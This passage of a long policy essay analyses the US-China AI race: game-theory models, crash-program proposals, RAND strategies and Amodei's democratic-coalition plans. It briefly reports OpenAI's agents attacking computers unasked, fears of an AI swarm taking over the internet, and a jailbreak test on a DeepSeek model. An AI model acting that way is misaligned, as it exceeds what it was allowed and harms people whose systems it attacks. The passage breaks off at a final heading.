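If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and each gets 2.

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation. With these payoffs, two countries that would each respond to a betrayal by never cooperating again could keep cooperating if each valued the next round at least half as much as the current one. But if a betrayal might produce a wonder weapon, the winner would face no later round in which the other country could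 punish it.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Suppose sabotage by either country leads to a reckless race in which both lose 2.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **The US sabotages** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each country does best to cooperate if it expects the other to, but it should still sabotage if it expects sabotage. The United States should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that China will. If the shared loss rises from 2 to 4, a 25% chance is enough. Fear of a common disaster can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even when the two countries trust each other less.

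*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual assumption that each side wants to build advanced AI regardless of what the other does. The objection is strong if leaders expect whoever builds superintelligence to lose control of it, and weak if they expect to control it. Game theory can't determine which they should expect.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and that AGI might then help governments understand each other. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. He expected AI to be able to do most economically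 valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier.

Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but so far the race has mostly become faster, not more open. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, withheld the methods behind their discoveries in cryptography. They had good reasons, but foreign governments learned that something important had happened without learning exactly what. Slowing down would not solve this by itself, since governments could still be left guessing.

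Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, so he worries less about war between great powers than about individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to turn a society against itself. If he is right, a nuclear power would not need to attack a rival's AGI project to protect its own deterrent, but its leaders might still attack if they doubted that the deterrent would survive.

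Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that a traditional arms control treaty would help. Military and civilian AI look so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. That could reduce false alarms about ordinary data centers, though a state planning a secret bid for dominance would have a strong incentive to break the rules.

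### Is China racing for AGI?

Chinese policy has emphasized using AI widely more than reaching AGI first. In August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and other smart products by 2027. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that most reports on official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition, with no sign that Chinese experts expected a sudden and profound disadvantage. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely considered AI powerful but governable.

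Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal since 2023. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A government that shared this view might fear American AGI as strong competition but would have less reason to fear losing its independence.

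Official writing about the dangers has become more alarmed. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces warnings about loss of control to a safety framework from 2024, which the government expanded in 2025. A newer framework warns that AI may start to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

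On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects that calls to slow AI are an attempt to hold China back.

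These Chinese warnings are mainly about AI escaping human control, a danger both countries share, so they offer some hope for the kind of cooperation in Root's final model. President Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to some "joint guardrails", though China's short account added little detail. But fear of losing control could also push China to sabotage an American project it considered reckless. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese authorities already see closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk. If China were planning sabotage, it probably wouldn't explain its reasons in a party journal.

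### Strategies that do not assume a winner

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to survive the race however it turns out, rather than try to win it or slow it down. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

In his paper for the collection, Mueller distinguishes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A government can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. Rideout relies mainly on the first. Spare data centers, backup power and better cyber defenses would all help, and unlike punishment, they would work even if nobody could tell who was behind an attack.

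However, a data center that can withstand sabotage is also a better place to build superintelligence in secret. China might see Rideout as preparation for a bid for dominance, and the United States would again have to convince it otherwise. Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", therefore combines similar protection with formal mutual promises not to attack AI projects, more transparency and better intelligence gathering. He thinks these measures could be enough because superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. The faster progress of 2026 makes it less certain that the steps will be small, but AI's abilities are still uneven.

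RAND's Freedom of Action strategy, published in September 2026, leaves open whether anyone can win. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the paper compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide moratorium, the destruction of foreign AI programs and, if all else fails, protected settlements where some people could survive. The choice among them depends on five uncertainties.

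| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defenses | Faster development looks better |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Build and use it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the US could keep its lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
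| Can a country suppress its rivals' AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead safely |

Since nobody knows the answers, RAND recommends preparing for several possibilities. The government would pay for safety research, track AI and computing power at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernize its security agencies and plan for emergencies. Most of this would be useful whether or not AGI proved decisive.

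Some options would still expire. If the United States led by seven months but needed a year to develop reliable inspections, it might have to either pause without them or keep racing while it developed them. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, thinks the country is mostly following the strategy RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. Under that strategy, the government might not have inspections ready when it needed them.

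## Should governments run a crash program to build AGI?

A crash program is a government-led effort to reach one technical goal quickly and at great cost, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Three American proposals from 2024 and early 2025 would apply that model to AGI or superintelligence. Private companies now spend so much on AI that a government would gain little by paying for more chips. It could still provide security and electricity and make competing companies work together, but it could do much of this without racing to build AGI itself.

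### Three proposals

Aschenbrenner describes a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a similar program first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, called for several programs at once in one of its *Memos to the President*.

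| Proposal | Who would own the work | Cost | What it would deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A joint venture of AI companies, cloud companies and the government | Trillions of dollars | Superintelligence by 2030, then new weapons to replace the whole US arsenal |
| The Commission | Companies would work under government contracts, with ownership of the result left open | No figure | AGI before China |
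| Special Competitive Studies Project | The government would have its own computing center, with nationalization of companies left open | No total, but "affordable" | Several AGI systems for national security |

Aschenbrenner presents his project mainly as a prediction. He expects it to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and the leading companies "voluntarily" merged. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. Allies would join under a pact like the one Britain and the United States made on the atomic bomb in 1943. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

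Aschenbrenner thinks a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, will push the government into action. Mythos came close to that in 2026, and the government responded with tests and export controls instead of a merger. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his main premises about AI but denies that a government takeover must follow. Events so far support this criticism, although his forecast has two years left.

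The Commission's 12 members approved their report unanimously. They wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts and have the Pentagon give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that they had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

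The evidence behind the recommendation is thin. Its chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, shows that China wants to lead in AI and has put perhaps $197.5 billion of state-led investment into its chip industry since 2014. But the chapter finds the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. The report mentions AGI only in the recommendation to build it and gives no evidence of a Chinese crash program.

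Kuiken answered that Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. This argument for insurance can be sound, but it would justify a crash program in almost any technology. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By late 1961, after the United States had greatly expanded its own missile programs, American intelligence had found only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

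A later USCC paper, *Two Loops* (2026), describes a different danger. Chinese factories that use open models produce industrial data, which China can use to improve its AI even without the best chips. If so, the United States could build AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing.

A memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project reported that two Beijing institutes openly aimed for AGI, while the United States had no national program with that goal. This is evidence of China's ambition more than of its scale, since the memo also reported that private AI investment in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023. The memo proposes a computing center on a military base near Washington, led by a general, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine program. A national infrastructure bank would lend to data center builders. The National Security Council would also prepare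 ways to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that rivals had turned against the United States, though China could make the same preparations against the proposed center.

### What could a state add?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which is less than $50 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of the money went to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The government had to pay for them because the bomb had no private customers.

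AI already has plenty of private funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Not all of that is for AI, but the total averages more per month than the entire Manhattan Project cost.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for the research group Epoch AI how large a training run a national project could carry out. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo program peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. A project that pooled the country's AI chips and spent at Apollo's rate for three years could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The existing trend would reach that scale about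 two years later.

The training run would use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on gas plants already planned for 2027. They add that training runs of this size usually need months of smaller tests first, which are hard to shorten by spending more.

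The four companies already plan to spend about three times what Apollo would cost today, so the estimate is more useful for judging the effect of pooling their chips. The companies divide their chips among competing projects and use many of them to serve customers. Berg and Ho calculate that putting the chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. If the United States leads China by seven months, pooling might extend the lead to 19 months, unless China pooled its own chips in response.

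AI companies buy new chips partly with revenue from customers. A government project that took over their data centers for long would have to replace that income and would interrupt services that hospitals, banks and the armed forces use. It would cost the government less to speed up permits for power plants, offer land on military bases, or let companies train models on classified data.

### What Washington has done

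American officials have compared AI to the Manhattan Project more readily than they have adopted the project's methods. In early 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "Manhattan Project 2", and Berg and Ho note that the Energy Department has repeatedly made the comparison.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. The mission aims to speed up science, including national security research, rather than to build AGI. It could still affect the military balance, because the Energy Department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

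An order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government would see companies' most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government also imposed export controls on Anthropic that month, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, which OpenAI initially did. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. These measures give Washington some of the control that Aschenbrenner wanted, but companies still own and fund the models and compete to build the next ones.

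Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Other officials have doubted that AGI is the right goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, the government should help companies sell AI abroad, and a secret national project would make that harder.

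### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has used a game to rehearse the decision a president might face. In its Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has passed a threshold it considers AGI and wants direct government support. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the president.

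RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times as part of a wider series of exercises. Rich Girven reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part in the series, in sessions of two hours. The series had reached 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. If the Two Moonshots sessions were of average size, around 80 people played it.

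The players disagreed about how to respond. Predd and colleagues report that players often favored more capital investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

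Both groups wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself. The players could not tell whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic or whether the American company had built AGI. A president with the same uncertainty might spend hundreds of billions of dollars responding to a Chinese program that was bound to fail. The exercise shows how informed people argue under pressure, but not which of them were right, because RAND invented the crisis and the players' decisions had no real consequences.

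### Objections and replies

A crash program could provoke rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this and therefore oppose an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, even though Schmidt's own think tank had proposed several such projects two months earlier. Rivals also sabotage the project in Root's simplest model of the race. The government could not easily hide a site that used more electricity than New York.

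Advocates of a crash program can reply that China already watches American companies race and may see little difference between those companies and the state. This is partly right, since the data centers would look much the same either way. But a law ordering the government to get AGI first would remove any doubt about its intentions, and Chinese leaders who wanted their own crash program could cite it.

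**Security.** *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of espionage alone makes a government project necessary, because no private company could withstand China's intelligence services once they made stealing its models their top priority. He is probably right that companies need help vetting staff and guarding data centers, but the government could provide that help without merging the companies or setting a deadline for AGI. Spies could also infiltrate a government project, as Soviet spies did the Manhattan Project.

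Who should control the finished system is a harder question. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he would rather trust a chain of command restrained for centuries by courts, laws and officers willing to refuse illegal orders. But he also points out that the head of the company wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need the officers' cooperation either. Public control would therefore be safer only if Congress and the courts could stop both the president and the machines.

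A single project would make it easier to slow down for safety. Suppose two American companies are a month apart and both about seven months ahead of China. If the leader pauses for three months to investigate a warning sign, its American competitor overtakes it. If they work as one project, they can pause for three months and still be about four months ahead. Aschenbrenner makes this point when he suggests the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

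But the people in charge would have to want to pause. The Pentagon's current AI strategy puts speed first. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer addressed which government should have AGI, but not whether either could control it. Merging the companies would also leave fewer independent researchers to notice a mistake.

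The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* suggests a crash program to make AI safe instead. The riskiest research would go to companies with special clearance, and every AI company under American jurisdiction would have to disclose research above a certain level of risk. This would probably alarm China less than a race for AGI, particularly if the United States shared the results. It could still help the United States build AGI sooner, since companies can deploy a powerful system with more confidence once they know how to control it.

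A program to build AGI would lack the clear test of success that the Manhattan Project had when its bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The Commission defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only equaled the best people would meet the first standard but not the second. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for humility because nobody knows how to define AGI or whether people could control it.

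Without an agreed goal, a contractor could declare success early to collect its payment, or declare AGI still out of reach to keep the contract. Congress could prevent some of this by paying for specific results, such as a data center that government hackers fail to break into. Congress would find it harder to specify when the race itself was over. The Manhattan Project, which began largely out of fear of a German bomb, continued after American investigators found documents in late 1944 showing that Germany was far from building one. Only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds.

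### Did companies sell Washington the race?

Many of the people who promote the race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company had Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, most of it in energy, chips and data centers.

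Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Meanwhile, a state-led effort to build AGI at scale would require centralizing computing power, and according to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), a political scientist at Georgia Tech, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and argues that both the hopes and the fears help sell products. Defense contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory, and large AI companies may gain from safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. AI's progress in 2026 makes such confidence hard to defend, but the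 incentives he describes exist whether or not AGI is near.

Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Leo Szilard, who helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb, had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Those with a stake also don't all favor the same policies. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Transformer itself discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Two months after his advertisement, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against an AGI Manhattan Project.

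A source's motive affects how much its claim is worth as evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret AGI program. If a company would warn of one 90% of the time whether or not it existed, its warning should leave the official's estimate at 20%. The official also shouldn't lower the estimate because the company profits. If a more careful source would give the same warning 90% of the time when the program existed and 30% of the time when it did not, the official should raise the estimate to about 43%.

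Arguments that anyone can check don't depend on trust in this way. Aschenbrenner's investments don't affect whether his arithmetic about research speed is correct, but they matter more when he predicts what a government will do or asks readers to accept his judgment. The hardest claims to assess are those that only a company with a stake in the answer can verify, such as how capable its unreleased models are. A government would need its own experts and access to those models before it could rely on such claims.

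## Should democracies seek military superiority through AI?

A government that rejects a crash program can still want its own companies to build the best AI first and its armed forces to use it. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, has argued since 2024 that democracies should become militarily superior this way. He has since proposed limits on how democracies use AI and, in September 2026, a slower pace of development. These aims conflict because democracies that use their lead to make AI safer have less of it left for military superiority.

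### How Amodei's strategy changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. It would secure its own supply of chips, keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and scale up its AI quickly. It would use military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become more isolated, until they gained more by accepting the same offer than by competing.

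The United States had already begun part of this in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Transformer reports that the restrictions were partly motivated by a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. North (2025), in a commentary on the essay, suggests the program was a disappointment. It helped create the IAEA and gave many countries research reactors. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. AI may be safer to share in this respect, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers can cut off a customer, whereas nobody could shut down India's reactor from abroad.

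Many countries would have reason to accept the offer. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries without their own leading AI models would by default get most of the risks of AI and few of the benefits. The United States needs partners too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains.

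In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that democracies had to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He doubted that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with powerful AI, and thought only comparably powerful AI could counter its drones and cyberattacks. He added that even a balance of power would leave each autocracy free to repress its own people, perhaps forever. He said selling chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

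Amodei argued in the same essay that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists under close oversight, because democracies might need both to defend themselves.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, called for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. It argued that the United States and its allies could get this lead by stopping chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centers abroad, and unauthorized distillation. It cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It said a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI and put them in a better position to discuss safety with China.

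By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's coalition looked more like a military alliance. Members would use AI to defend each other, jointly produce enough drones, and share intelligence. They would also coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would eventually join.

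In September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his condition that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In November, Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He wanted to keep the export controls while the United States pursued safety coordination with China, and he welcomed a planned hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

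### What other AI leaders have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case before Amodei did. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, he presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He wanted the American side to protect its models from theft, build more data centers and help set international rules.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also wants democracies to lead but has put more emphasis on international institutions. In February 2025 he and his colleague James Manyika wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security. At the same time, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That month Hassabis also suggested an international research center for AGI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, with a separate body to monitor unsafe projects.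 Such a center would be hard to combine with a strategy of outclassing China if China joined it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed about secrecy, arguing in July 2024 that closed models would still reach China because spies could steal them on a thumb drive. He thought the United States and its allies would do better by publishing their models and improving them faster than anyone else. Four months later, Meta allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use its models. Zuckerberg's approach would share AI's benefits more widely than Amodei's, but it would give up most of the military advantage that Amodei wants democracies to have.

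These leaders all sell AI or give it away to attract users, so their agreement that American companies should lead is weak evidence that they are right. Their willingness to slow down is more informative, because it could cost them money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze the companies' current positions would therefore benefit Anthropic.

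Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint and sides with President Trump, who treats AI as a race that America has to win. Amodei once accepted the main premise of this objection, telling ChinaTalk in an interview that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States alone slowed down. He tries to answer the objection with his condition about China.

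### Can anyone win a race to AGI?

In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has worked on AI safety since 2017, responded to Amodei's first essay. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to save time.

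This argument grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. But he thinks researchers can now make better use of extra time. He believes slowing down in 2023 to study AI's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them.

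Advocates reply that a lead gives companies time for safety work. A company with a rival close behind may skip tests it would run if it were a year ahead. *2028* adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about criminals using Chinese AI, but they are weaker evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence.

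Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. With a seven-month lead, American companies could stop for seven months or work at half of China's speed for 14 months, but either choice would delay them by only seven months. To gain a year or two under Amodei's condition, democracies would need the longer lead that *2028* recommends or an agreement with China.

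By the end of those seven months, China would also have caught up, and the military superiority would be gone. Chinese companies might slow down a little too, since they learn partly from American models. But democracies would still have to decide how much of their lead to keep for defense, and Amodei's condition allows them to use up all of it.

Most safety measures would set the United States back far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have requested would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage from 10 times to 9.8. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against safety tests, though a stronger one against a year-long pause.

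A lead also would not stop other countries from building dangerous AI. If American companies built a safe superintelligence, China could still build an unsafe one seven months later. The coalition would have to persuade China not to build it, show China how to build it safely, or use force. The coalition might also rely on its own AI to contain the Chinese one, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

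Much of the disagreement is about how likely people are to lose control of AI. One reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out that permanent authoritarian rule is possible only if people keep that control. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous an authoritarian lead would be and still disagree about whether to race. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Choice | Chance of losing control | Chance that an autocracy wins if people keep control | Chance of either disaster |
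|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly easy to control | Race | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| AI is fairly easy to control | Slow down | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| AI is hard to control | Race | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| AI is hard to control | Slow down | 20% | 40% | 52% |

If human extinction and dictatorship are equally bad, racing is better when AI is fairly easy to control, and slowing down is better when it is hard. Someone who considers extinction much worse would slow down in more cases.

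Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and use to reach particular goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards and ban AGI until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects countries to do this out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty.

Some readers objected that this definition assumes the hard part is already solved, since everyone already wants "AI that people can control." Another noted that someone could use a controllable tool to help write an uncontrollable one. Another asked what the United States should do if China clearly meant to race regardless, and saw no options except joining the race or hoping China would change its mind. Tegmark told a different reader that Chinese leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western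 ones. The warning in *Qiushi* in November 2026 gives his claim some support, though China has not offered to stop.

### What counts as a lead?

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but asks what it should lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters militarily only if it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China would have a serious advantage if it could hack American weapons in ways defenders could neither detect nor repair.

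Amodei fears that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories and organized military units, so an American lead in AI models might not prevent Chinese domination.

Anthropic partly accepts this. *2028* describes competition on four fronts: model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the change. It says intelligence is the most important, but that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It also predicts that new abilities in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination will reach the field in weeks, though that speed is plausible only for software.

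Uncertainty about the length of the lead matters more now that Amodei has tied the permitted slowdown to it. Judged by open-weight models, the lead could be three months on general tests or six to seven months in hacking, and a company that wanted to keep racing could choose the shorter figure.

"Superiority" also doesn't specify when a coalition would have enough military power. A more specific goal, such as being able to keep Chinese hackers out of power grids and sink a fleet on its way to Taiwan, would be easier to judge. China could see that such a goal did not threaten its nuclear deterrent, which might make it less afraid.

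### States outside the coalition

Amodei's coalition is meant to make staying outside unattractive, and an excluded state might use force before its position became hopeless. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects. *2028* expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but China would see that advantage coming and would be most tempted to launch a preventive attack before it was complete.

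*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critique of Amodei's January essay, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that American policy risks conflict with China and undermines work on global safety rules.

Restricting trade with a rival has sometimes led to war, but not always. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, about 80% of which came from America. Japan had reserves for less than two years, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years without causing a war. The Soviet Union had its own oil and, for nearly all of that time, its own nuclear weapons.

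China today is more like the Soviet Union than like Japan. It makes some of its own chips, has a nuclear deterrent and would suffer terribly in a war. It would become more like Japan if its leaders came to believe that American AI would soon make their deterrent useless. Ordinary export controls are therefore less likely to provoke an attack than a public promise to outclass China militarily.

### Who would restrain the leader?

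Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among those who might abuse it, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can attack it. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

In his June essay, he therefore proposes that autonomous weapons obey court orders and laws as well as commanders. Judges or a legal panel might have an off switch. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, which is currently legal.

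These rules would mainly protect people inside the coalition and would do little to stop its strongest member from using AI to coerce another country. Current Affairs objects that Amodei is helping to give this power to the American military under President Trump, who it says had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The magazine also considers Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies much too simple.

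The other members would have some influence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so Washington could not easily build AI without them. But the United States has the best models and most of the computing power. It could use export controls to pressure an ally, as it did with Anthropic in June. To prevent this, a coalition could agree in advance on who may cut off a member and for what reasons.

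### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

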